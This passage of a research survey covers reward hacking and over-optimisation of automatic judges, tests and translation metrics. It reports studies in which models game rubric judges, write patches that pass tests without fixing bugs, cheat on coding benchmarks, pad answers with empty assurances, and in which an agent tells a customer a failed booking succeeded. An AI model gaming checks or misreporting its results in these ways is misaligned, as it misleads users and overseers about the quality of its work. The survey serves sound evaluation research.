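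Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer medical and scientific questions, with either a weaker or a stronger judge grading its answers. A panel of three leading models graded the same answers but played no part in training. Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

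| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits rejected by the panel, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| New credits rejected by the panel, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28% |

A judge that agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria before training was thus wrong about most of what the model later learned to do. Again, agreement on ordinary outputs did little to predict how well the judge would work as a training target. The judges' most common error was to mark a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part. They also gave credit for claims that the answer never stated, or for anything on the right topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, with a similar mix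 of error types.

A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. In the medical run that used one, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it compared them without rubrics. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

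The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. ROUGE had a simpler version of the same flaw.

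No human raters took part in these comparisons. However, AI judges have usually erred in favour of longer answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain their preference for the shorter ones here. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once, and their explanation is based on correlations.

Models can also exploit a judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the known exploits and introduces a testbed that adds chosen biases to a judge to study how they trigger reward hacking.

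### Changing the rubric during training

A rubric that stays fixed during training gives a model time to find its weaknesses. If opening every answer with a tidy list satisfies the criterion "well organised", the model earns that reward on every question. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore removed a random share of the criteria at each training step. They still graded all answers to the same question on the same criteria, so the scores remained comparable.

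They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model without this change, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs at least 20 times as much per token, graded the model's answers to medical questions from a separate benchmark. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. If one judge were stricter than the other by a fixed amount, both scores would have moved in the same direction. Sonnet's errors could still have changed as the answers changed, so the team also examined which criteria GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited, and found signs of formulaic answers.

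The table gives average scores from the stronger judge between steps 400 and 600.

| Share of criteria removed | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Removing criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the science benchmark, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with all the criteria and 16.4 points with half of them removed. The peaks were similar. The training reward was also almost the same, at 94.8% and 95.7%, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed most of the difference.

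Near-duplicate criteria weaken this method. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only one time in eight. Removing them as a group raises that chance to one in two, and Yang and colleagues report that doing so further improved the stronger judge's score.

### Judges that pass failed tasks

AI judges also grade agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as booking systems. Here the judge can be wrong about the basic fact of whether the agent did what the user asked. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline booking that failed because the payment did not add up. The agent told the customer the booking had succeeded, and a judge with a generic rubric passed the agent.

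The study, from August 2026, tried to correct such errors by grounding the rubric in real outcomes:

1. The judge graded 85 transcripts of customer-service tasks whose true outcomes were known from the state of the database.
2. A language model read the cases that the judge had got wrong, together with the true outcomes, and rewrote the rubric.
3. After several rounds, the team kept the version that agreed best with the outcomes of 26 other transcripts.
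4. The judge then applied this rubric to new tasks without seeing their outcomes.

The team repeated the procedure for online shopping tasks.

| Result on new tasks | Generic rubric | Grounded rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Failed customer-service tasks that the judge passed | 9 of 52 (17%) | 6 of 52 (12%) |
| Failed shopping tasks that the judge passed | 23 of 47 (49%) | 22 of 47 (47%) |
| Successful customer-service tasks that the judge recognised | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

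Grounding removed a third of the false passes in customer service (the paper reports "about half") but made almost no difference in shopping. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. A judge that marked every customer-service task as failed would have been 84% accurate.

Even with the better rubric, six of the eight customer-service transcripts that the judge passed were failures. A developer who trained the agent on only those eight would have been teaching it mostly from failed attempts. The same small model, with 7 billion parameters, served as both agent and judge, so stronger judges may do better. But nobody had yet trained an agent to score well with this judge, and the experiments with rubrics suggest that such training would increase the share of undeserved passes.

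Letting the judge try out the result is a more direct form of grounding. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a judge that opens a generated web page in a browser and uses it as a visitor would. Longer programs could sway judges that only read the code, but this judge resisted that effect.

### Do rewards that can be checked exactly escape the problem?

For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead of a judge. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats this as a rubric with one criterion, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Such checks avoid a judge's errors, such as rewarding flattery or a confident tone. But like other rubrics, they may leave out something important. Unit tests run a program on only a few inputs, so it can pass them all and still be wrong on others.

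*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measures how often tests reward wrong code. One open coding model was trained on thousands of attempted bug fixes that its developers had kept because they passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these fixes and the correct ones on additional inputs. In 19.4% of cases, the results differed in a situation that the bug report described. An AI reviewer examined these cases and judged 6.9% of the 873 fixes to be wrong. A second, stricter AI reviewer brought the share that at least one of them judged wrong to 10.5%. In another training set, the first reviewer's figure was 5.4%. One wrong fix in that set applied a cookie to every subdomain of a website, which the setting was meant to prevent.

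Most of the rewarded fixes were therefore sound. The tests were less reliable when a model searched for their gaps. For each of 49 bugs, Rajan asked two versions of Claude to write a patch that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. The older version, Sonnet 4, found a passing patch that behaved differently from the correct fix for 22.4% of the bugs, and the newer Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%. On inputs that the bug report mentioned, where a difference is more clearly an error, the figures were 8.2% and 21.8%. So a test suite that is adequate for training one model may be too weak for its successor.

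Models that learn to cheat while training on checkable rewards can also cheat on other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a simple environment where cheating was possible, then tested them on ordinary programming problems. For one model, 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. The study used an AI monitor to identify them, because a solution that fails hidden tests may contain an ordinary mistake.

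Developers can repair much of this. *The Verification Horizon* reports that an agent passed 28.57% of tasks on three software benchmarks by cheating and 40.22% honestly. After the Qwen team filtered out badly specified tasks and began monitoring how the agent reached its solutions, cheating passes fell to 0.56% and honest passes rose to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, even though the agent's real performance improved by half. The team expects such repairs to become less effective over time, and argues that developers will have to keep improving their checks as models become more capable.

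## When does combining several metrics help?

Combining metrics helps when they make different mistakes. If one metric overrates an output and the others do not, that output is less likely to rank first. In the main human test of this idea in translation, a broad combination of metrics picked better translations than greedy decoding, while single metrics generally did not. But averaging does not remove a mistake that all the metrics share, and strong enough optimisation tends to exploit it.

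### Why diversity matters more than number

Suppose that k metrics each measure quality plus an error. The errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ². Averaging divides the sum by k and therefore its variance by k²:

error variance of the average = [kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] / k² = σ²[r + (1 − r)/k]

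If k metrics have errors with variance σ² and pairwise correlation r, the error of their average has variance σ²[r + (1 − r)/k]. Adding metrics shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below rσ². Averaging five metrics reduces the variance to 0.80σ² when r is 0.75 and to 0.36σ² when r is 0.2. Just two metrics with a correlation of 0.2 reduce it to 0.60σ², which is lower than any number of metrics with a correlation of 0.75 can achieve.

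The next table shows the ordinary-noise model's results for these figures, assuming 100 candidates and a variance of 1 for quality and for each metric's error.

| Score used for selection | Error variance | Winner's quality | Overestimate in its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metric | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Five metrics, r = 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.87 | 1.50 |
| Two metrics, r = 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.98 | 1.19 |
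| Five metrics, r = 0.2 | 0.36 | 2.15 | 0.77 |
| Perfect metric | 0 | 2.51 | 0 |

Combining five diverse metrics cuts the overestimate by 56% but raises quality by only 21%. Developers can therefore expect a combination to make scores more believable, but not to improve the texts as much.

Combining metrics can help more against rare defects. In the earlier example, one output in 1,000 had a quality of −5 and a score of 6. If only one of five metrics scores that output at 6 and the others score it at −5, its average is −2.8 and it will not be selected. With r = 0.2, the best of 100 ordinary candidates has an average score of about 2.9 across the five metrics, so the defective output is usually selected only if at least four of them score it at 6. If all five do, combining them offers no protection.

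### How much do real judges' errors overlap?

By the same formula, a combination of k metrics is equivalent to k/[1 + (k − 1)r] independent ones. This number cannot exceed 1/r, however many metrics are combined.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

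The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. That comparison slightly favours the best judge, because identifying it requires a set of correct answers. Cleverer ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

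*SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of judges to check machine-made labels for e-commerce, found similar overlap, but its panel beat every one of its members. The 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for an existing one. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open judges were worth only 3.51 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

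### A human test of combined translation metrics

Kovacs and colleagues tested combinations of metrics on translation in 2024. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, produce 128 candidates per sentence. They used twelve reference-based metrics for MBR decoding and five QE metrics for best-of-n selection. The metrics included MetricX, several COMET models, BLEURT, YiSi, BLEU, chrF and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference. For African and Indian languages, the team added versions of COMET built for those languages.

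Their main way of combining metrics was to average ranks:

1. Each metric ranks all 128 candidates.
2. The program averages each candidate's ranks across the metrics.
3. The candidate with the best average is the output.

The combination that did best with human raters used a varied set of metrics whose licences permit commercial use, including learned metrics, quality estimation and word overlap. The table gives automatic scores averaged over 14 language pairs. Higher scores are better for every metric except MetricX. The versions of xCOMET and CometKiwi in the table were not part of the combination.

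| Output | MetricX | xCOMET | CometKiwi | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| Best candidate by QE version of MetricX | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 |
| Rank average | 1.09 | 85.2 | 79.5 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 57.4 |

MBR with MetricX looks slightly better than the rank average on xCOMET, but human raters disagreed. They gave MQM scores to 400 segments in each of six language pairs: English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and Chinese into English. The same rater scored every version of a given segment, so a strict rater could not put one system at a disadvantage. The rank average had the best overall score, significantly better than greedy decoding, and came first in every pair except English–Hindi.

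Selecting translations with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. It was significantly worse in four cases: MetricX for Chinese–English, the QE version of MetricX for English–Malayalam, and the regional COMET models for English–Swahili and English–Malayalam.

The team also published MQM penalties by type of text for the German and Chinese pairs. The third column of scores is for a two-step method that used the QE version of MetricX to keep the best 32 candidates, then MBR with MetricX to choose among them.

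| Type of text | Greedy | MetricX alone | QE filter, then MetricX | Rank average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.05 | 2.16 |
| English–German, user reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 3.09 | 2.81 |
| English–German, social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| English–German, speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.61 | 2.88 |
| Chinese–English, news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Chinese–English, user reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.39 | 2.06 |
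| Chinese–English, manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 2.76 | 1.58 |

The rank average beat greedy decoding on five of the seven types, although none of these differences is significant by itself. Using two closely related versions of MetricX one after the other beat greedy decoding on only two types. This is consistent with the arithmetic, but the two methods also differ in how many metrics they use and how they combine them.

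### The seller who had not shipped yet

One sentence from the study shows how combining metrics can remove an error. In the Chinese source, a customer phones to ask whether an order has been sent. The next sentence means "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." MBR with MetricX and MBR with xCOMET both chose a translation that says the seller has run out of stock.

| Translation | MQM penalty | MetricX | QE version of MetricX | xCOMET | CometKiwi | COMET |
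|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon." | 1 | 0.659 | 0.88 | 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Chosen by MetricX and xCOMET: the seller does not "have it in stock yet" | 11 | 0.259 | 0.94 | 1.000 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Chosen by CometKiwi: the order "was not ready yet" | 0 | 0.264 | 0.67 | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

Lower values are better for the penalty and both versions of MetricX. If the five metrics each rank the three translations, the out-of-stock version comes first twice and last three times, for an average rank of 2.2. The greedy version averages 2.0 and the flawless one 1.8, so the flawless one has the best average rank and is selected.

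The real combination ranked all 128 candidates, used more metrics and compared candidates with one another instead of with a human reference. It chose "The seller said not yet, it will be shipped in the afternoon", which lost two points for fluency but got the facts right. Kovacs and colleagues' explanation for the overall result is that each metric has biases that favour some bad translations, but the biases differ, so the other metrics can outweigh it.

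### Why did earlier tests favour a single metric?

The failure of single metrics was a surprise because MBR with one metric had clearly beaten the standard method in the 2021 Google experiment with BLEURT, and other studies with human raters had produced the same result.

Kovacs and colleagues suspect that translation systems changed in the meantime. In 2021, human translations were far better than machine output. In the new study, Gemini's greedy output beat the human references in all six language pairs and contained few fluency errors. If older gains came mostly from better fluency and style, there was little room for more of them, and the metric's mistakes about meaning began to dominate.

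The penalties for Chinese user reviews fit this account. MBR with MetricX cut the fluency penalty from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy penalty from 1.23 to 2.36. The rank average had penalties of 0.34 for fluency and 1.35 for accuracy. The team also considered whether unfamiliar types of text had misled the metrics, but found no clear pattern. They estimated from correlations with the human scores that a different single metric would not have done much better, though they could only check this on translations that some method had already selected.

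The study has several limitations. Only one person rated each translation. All the candidates came from one model, which is now old, and the segments were short. Human raters did not assess combinations beyond 128 candidates, so the result does not show how long the advantage would last under stronger optimisation.

### Mean, median, lowest score or veto?

A developer who has several metrics still has to decide how to combine them. In the invented example below, five metrics score four translations. Higher values are better, except for average rank.

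| Translation | Five scores | Mean | Average rank | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good, but the fourth metric uses a faulty reference | 8, 8, 8, 2, 8 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 8 | 2 |
| B: dull but acceptable | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 6 | 6 |
| C: in the wrong language, which only the fifth metric detects | 9, 9, 9, 9, 0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 9 | 0 |
| D: poor, but the first metric wildly overrates it | 20, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5 | 5 |

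The mean selects D, the average rank and the median select C, and the lowest score selects B. None of them selects A. If a program rejects C for its language before the metrics are combined, the average rank and the median both select A.

The mean suits small, independent errors because it uses all the information in the scores, but one huge error can dominate it. Ranks and medians limit the effect of such an error, but ranks ignore the size of a difference. In the seller example, a gap of 0.001 on xCOMET counted as much as a gap of 0.13 on CometKiwi. Ranks and medians can also hide a serious fault that only one metric detects.

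Judging each text by its lowest score or worst rank protects against a fault that only one metric detects. But good texts can be rejected because of the least reliable metric, so this works best when every metric is reasonably accurate for the language and task.

Filtering with one metric and choosing with another mainly saves computation. If a QE metric cuts 128 candidates to 32, MBR needs about 1,000 comparisons instead of 16,000. The filter can remove gross errors, but the second metric can still select a remaining candidate with an error that it wrongly rewards. Hard constraints suit faults that a program can identify reliably and that no other merit can make up for. WALAR's reward, for instance, gives any translation in the wrong language the minimum score.

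There is little evidence that elaborate rules for combining metrics generally beat a plain mean. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) used five automatic judges to select from 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. A small model wrote the answers, and only about 3% were right, so the judges had few correct answers to select.

| Way of selecting | Share of selected answers that were correct |
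|---|---|
| Best single judge, chosen on other problems | 7.5% |
| Plain mean of five judges | 10.0% |
| Lowest of the five scores | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Weights fitted to the judges' correlated errors | 10.8% |

None of the alternatives differed significantly from the plain mean. Averaging five judges raised the share of correct answers by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge and clearly reduced the overestimate in the winning scores. As in the noise model, averaging made the scores more trustworthy than the modest gain in quality might suggest. For translation, Kovacs and colleagues also tried medians and worst ranks, but their human raters saw only translations selected by rank averages and two-step filters.

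### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea on reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They repeated the 2022 gold-model experiment with five small reward models instead of one. All five learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In half of the experiments, the team reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

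They compared the mean and the lowest of the five rewards with a rule that penalises disagreement:

reward = mean of the five − λ × variance of the five

λ sets the strength of the penalty. With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 candidates, all three rules achieved a higher final gold score than a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score still peaked and then fell when the team optimised the plain mean, but not when they used either of the more cautious rules.

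Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when the team added a small penalty on KL divergence. With a single reward model, the team needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five members of the ensemble.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human preferences. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, which also gave each copy a different sample of text, and turned each copy into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best.

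That disagreement made the reward models useful to combine. The team used the mean reward to select summaries, and a larger reward model compared these with summaries from the original system. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with one reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that did not. Ensembles also did better according to a separate AI judge. Of the rules the team tried for combining scores, the mean was usually the best or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives.

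The remaining failures were ones on which all the ensemble members agreed. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague claim is harder to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models can all extrapolate wrongly in the same way when outputs are far from their training data, which leaves no disagreement to penalise.

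The choice of labels may explain much of the difference between the two studies. In the gold-model experiment, the added noise was random and the gold model's preferences were correct by definition, so a bias toward lists or length that every reward model picks up from human preference data could not count as an error. With human labels, reward models can share such errors, and ensembling does little to correct them.

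Later work has mostly tried to reduce the memory and computing time that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three full reward models with one network that has three output layers, and reached a similar gold score. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other designs that share most of a network or average the weights of several models, and proposes merging a reward model's specialised sub-networks into one. These designs save both memory and time, but reward models that share pretraining also share more of their errors, so an ensemble built this way is likely to be less diverse than one made of separately trained models.

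### Is an ensemble just one more target?

A natural objection is that an ensemble also takes in a text and returns a single number. It is therefore one metric, and a system can over-optimise it like any other. The objection is correct, but how soon this happens depends on the errors. For errors with light tails, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overestimate in the best of n candidates is at most

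√(2v log n)

where v is the error variance of the combined score, and any constant bias comes on top. Combining metrics makes v smaller, but the limit still grows with the number of candidates. A single metric with v = 1 reaches a certain limit at 100 candidates. Five metrics with an error correlation of 0.75 reach the same limit at about 320, and five with a correlation of 0.2 at about 360,000.

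Diverse metrics can therefore allow much more optimisation. But this calculation assumes that the metrics' errors stay equally correlated however far the search goes, which is optimistic because selection favours outputs that most of the metrics overrate.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw an ensemble fail in this way. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The reward depended on the probability that an evaluator model, given each solution, assigned to "Yes" in response to the question "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer."

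They then averaged the rewards from four different evaluators, one of which was the model being trained. The reward rose more smoothly, but the same collapse still happened late in training. The model had found formulas that most of the evaluators accepted.

Adding more evaluators of the same kind would not reliably have given a warning. If all of them overrate a text by two points, their scores match those that accurate evaluators would give a text two points better. Afrin and Shihab use this to prove that no analysis of the scores alone can identify a shared error. Metrics that agree may therefore all be wrong, although disagreement can show that at least one of them is.

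Giving an evaluator outside information can help. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined slightly. These few known answers helped more than three extra evaluators did. The problems had exact answers, so the result may not carry over to translations or summaries, which have no single correct answer.

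### Optimising a combination and reporting several scores

A program that uses several metrics to choose outputs has to merge them into one number or ranking. Evaluating outputs doesn't require merging the metrics, and doing so can hide disagreements between them, as it did in AUTORANK.

Keeping one metric out of the optimised combination for evaluation adds little error to the combination. If there are five metrics with an error correlation of 0.2, holding one out raises the combination's error variance from 0.36σ² to 0.40σ².

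In *Quit While You're Ahead*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show how separate metric scores can be informative. They report that nearly all top systems in recent WMT competitions select among candidate translations, either when translating or when preparing training data. To save time, they developed a method that stops generating candidates once the best score stops improving. The table shows results for the translation model Hy-MT2 on the 2024 WMT test set, with candidates selected by CometKiwi score. Higher scores are better for every metric except MetricX.

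| Candidates generated | CometKiwi | chrF++ | xCOMET | MetricX | GEMBA judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 0.829 | 48.77 | 0.881 | 2.98 | −2.03 |
| Stopped later | 0.834 | 48.19 | 0.882 | 2.96 | −2.16 |
| All 512 | 0.837 | 47.67 | 0.880 | 2.98 | −2.37 |

More candidates raised the CometKiwi score, as they must on average. Scores from the two other learned metrics barely changed, while the word-overlap and AI-judge scores got worse. Averaging all five metrics would have obscured this pattern. Results were similar for a second translation model, but for a third, the AI judge slightly favoured using the full set of candidates over the earliest stopping point. No human rated these outputs, so the results justify a closer look but do not prove that the extra candidates did harm.

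Using several judges also does not multiply the evidence. If ten judges compare the same 100 pairs of answers, the sample is still 100 pairs, not 1,000 independent observations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared the two ways of counting on repeated samples of 100 pairs. Treating every vote as independent gave a statistically significant result in 79% of samples, while counting each pair once gave one in 52%.

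## Which errors can simple automatic checks catch?

Simple programs can catch gross faults such as empty text, the wrong language, endless repetition or a changed number. They take very little computation to run on every output, and they expose many of the faults that appear when developers optimise a system for a metric. They cannot check whether a fluent sentence has the right meaning. Before making a metric a target, developers can also test it by deliberately giving it text with these faults and checking whether the score falls.

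### Checks on the outputs

Most of these checks compare a simple property of the output with the source. Suppose a system has to translate the German sentence "Das Museum schloss 2019, nachdem Anna Berg das Gebäude verkauft hatte", which means "The museum closed in 2019 after Anna Berg sold the building." The table lists some invented outputs and the checks that would flag them.

| Output | Check that flags it |
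|---|---|
| (nothing) | Empty text |
| Das Museum schloss 2019, nachdem Anna Berg das Gebäude verkauft hatte. | Copied source, language |
| Le musée a fermé en 2019 après la vente du bâtiment par Anna Berg. | Language |
| The museum closed. | Length ratio, numbers, names |
| The museum closed in 2019 in 2019 in 2019 in 2019 after Anna Berg sold the building. | Repetition |
| The museum closed in 2016 after Anna Berg sold the building. | Numbers |
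| The museum closed in 2019 after Anna Borg sold the building. | Names |
| The museum opened in 2019 after Anna Berg sold the building. | None |
| The museum closed in 2019 after Anna Berg bought the building. | None |

The length ratio is the output's length divided by the source's. A copying check measures how many of the output's four-word runs also occur in the source. A repetition check counts n-grams that recur within one text. It should also count identical outputs for different sources, which would have caught a BLEURT-trained system that gave the same hotel review for hundreds of source sentences.

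Every check raises some false alarms. A number check that compares digits will flag a translation that correctly writes "12" as "twelve". A name check can flag a correct name because its spelling changes in another alphabet or it takes a grammatical ending. Developers should therefore run each check on good human translations first. If the number check flags 4% of those, flagging 5% of a system's translations is no cause for concern, but flagging 15% is.

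### Language checks at WMT25

Kocmi and colleagues ran fastText, a language-identification program, on the 2025 competition entries. They marked a system as problematic for a language if fastText identified more than 10% of the system's outputs as being in the wrong language.

Serbian produced the most alarms, with 13 systems in Latin script and 9 in Cyrillic. The program often labelled the text as Croatian or Bosnian, which are very similar to Serbian. When the organisers converted the same outputs to Cyrillic, the program recognised them as Serbian, so they attributed most of these alarms to the program's mistakes.

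The program flagged six systems each for Marathi and Kannada, and those problems were real. Some of the Marathi outputs were partly or mostly in Hindi, which uses the same script. Many Kannada outputs contained the script used for Hindi, an error visible at a glance. The program also helped the organisers find outputs that copied large parts of the English source, particularly from CommandR7B and EuroLLM-9B, and some that contained only the word "FAILED".

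When a language check flags outputs, that is therefore a reason to read some of them, especially if the suspected language is closely related to the right one. The check can also miss errors if its categories are too broad. For example, WMT's raters rejected translations in Standard Arabic because Egyptian Arabic was required, but a program that labelled both as "Arabic" would have passed them.

### Testing a metric with bad text

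In 2024, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* reported how two versions of COMET scored obviously wrong text. The table gives average scores for German–English on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Text scored | COMET | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Real machine translation | 0.855 | 0.794 |
| Empty text | 0.353 | 0.537 |
| Fluent but unrelated sentence | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Unrelated sentence with its words shuffled | 0.264 | 0.307 |

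Both metrics scored the real translations well above the bad text on average. But CometKiwi scored empty text higher than a fluent unrelated sentence, and for 8 of the 550 source sentences it scored empty text higher than the real translation. An average hides such exceptions, but best-of-n selection could pick the empty text if it were among the candidates.

COMET penalised output in the wrong language too little. For translation into Ukrainian, it gave 0.832 to the Ukrainian output and 0.807 to a Russian translation of the same text. A Chinese translation scored 0.540, higher than unrelated Ukrainian sentences, which scored 0.472. The paper recommends setting the score to zero for any output that is empty or in the wrong language, and reporting a word-overlap metric as well.

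Newer metrics have similar faults. In *Remedy-R*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) tested several on a public set of degenerate translations and on 50 unrelated sentences. Remedy-R is their own AI judge, which writes an analysis before giving a score. Scores run from 0 to 100, except for MetricX, which runs from −25 to 0. A reliable metric should give low scores in every column.

| Metric | Empty | Copied source | Wrong language | Unrelated |
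|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 57 | 70 | 68 | 45 |
| CometKiwi | 55 | 52 | 83 | 42 |
| xCOMET | 74 | 82 | 86 | 20 |
| MetricX-24, with reference | −9.6 | −12.6 | −3.1 | −24.2 |
| GPT-4 with a GEMBA prompt | 14 | 11 | 14 | 1 |
| Remedy-R with 7 billion parameters, no reference | 1 | 90 | 33 | 2 |
| Remedy-R with 32 billion parameters, no reference | 0 | 1 | 8 | 4 |

The training data for xCOMET and MetricX included synthetic examples of empty or invented translations, but xCOMET still gave empty text a score of 74. The two sizes of Remedy-R had the same design and training method, yet one scored copied source text at 90 and the other at 1. Developers therefore have to test the exact model they will use as the optimisation target.

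### Does copying the source pay?

At WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues tested whether CometKiwi-XL, a QE metric used in the automatic ranking, would give a perfect score to a perfect copy of the source. They replaced the first part of each human reference with the same share of the source text. For comparison, they also scored the rest of the reference alone.

| Share of the text replaced | With copied source | With that part left out |
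|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| All | 0.23 | – |

The score fell steadily as the share of copied text rose. Copying a passage lowered the score about as much as not translating it, so this metric gave no incentive to copy.

Some metrics give high scores to output that copies the source instead of translating it. In a test by Tan and colleagues, xCOMET gave copied sources 82 out of 100. Liu and colleagues report that training a model on a quality estimation reward could lead it to just repeat its source sentences.

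The contrast shows that developers cannot infer a metric's behaviour from its type. CometKiwi and CometKiwi-XL are closely related, but one scored copies at 0.52 and the other scored correct references at 0.55 in a separate test. The tests used different texts and models, so both scores are hard to interpret without a score for good translations of the same sources. WMT's experiment included that baseline, but the *Remedy-R* table does not.

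A metric's faulty scoring of copied text can go unnoticed in ordinary outputs. Among the WMT25 entries, the correlation between xCOMET's score and the amount of copied text was 0.06, so developers need to test for copying deliberately.

### Changing one fact

Small factual errors are harder to detect than empty or copied text. Kim and colleagues corrupted the human reference and left the system's translation unchanged. A metric that also uses the source text should detect the error in the reference and not give the translation a higher score because of it. The table shows how often each metric did so, averaged over translation from English into German, Chinese and Korean.

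| Change to the reference | xCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sentence added | 3% | 0% |
| Meaning reversed by adding or removing "not" | 7% | 4% |
| Replaced with a translation in another language | 12% | 14% |
| One name swapped | 38% | 30% |

If a change had no systematic effect on the score, the rate would be about 50%, so both metrics were weak at detecting a single wrong name. The exact figures may be unreliable, however, because the chrF score rose by an average of 43 points on the texts with swapped names. A different name should lower the overlap with a correct translation, so GPT-5.5, which produced these references, probably changed more than the names. Developers who build such a test should confirm that each pair of texts differs only in the intended fact.

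Kim and colleagues also tried to detect bad references by measuring the difference between a metric's scores with and without a reference. With xCOMET, this method detected copied source text and references taken from a neighbouring passage fairly well, but it detected swapped names no better than chance. A program that extracts and compares names directly may therefore find errors that a combination of metric scores misses.

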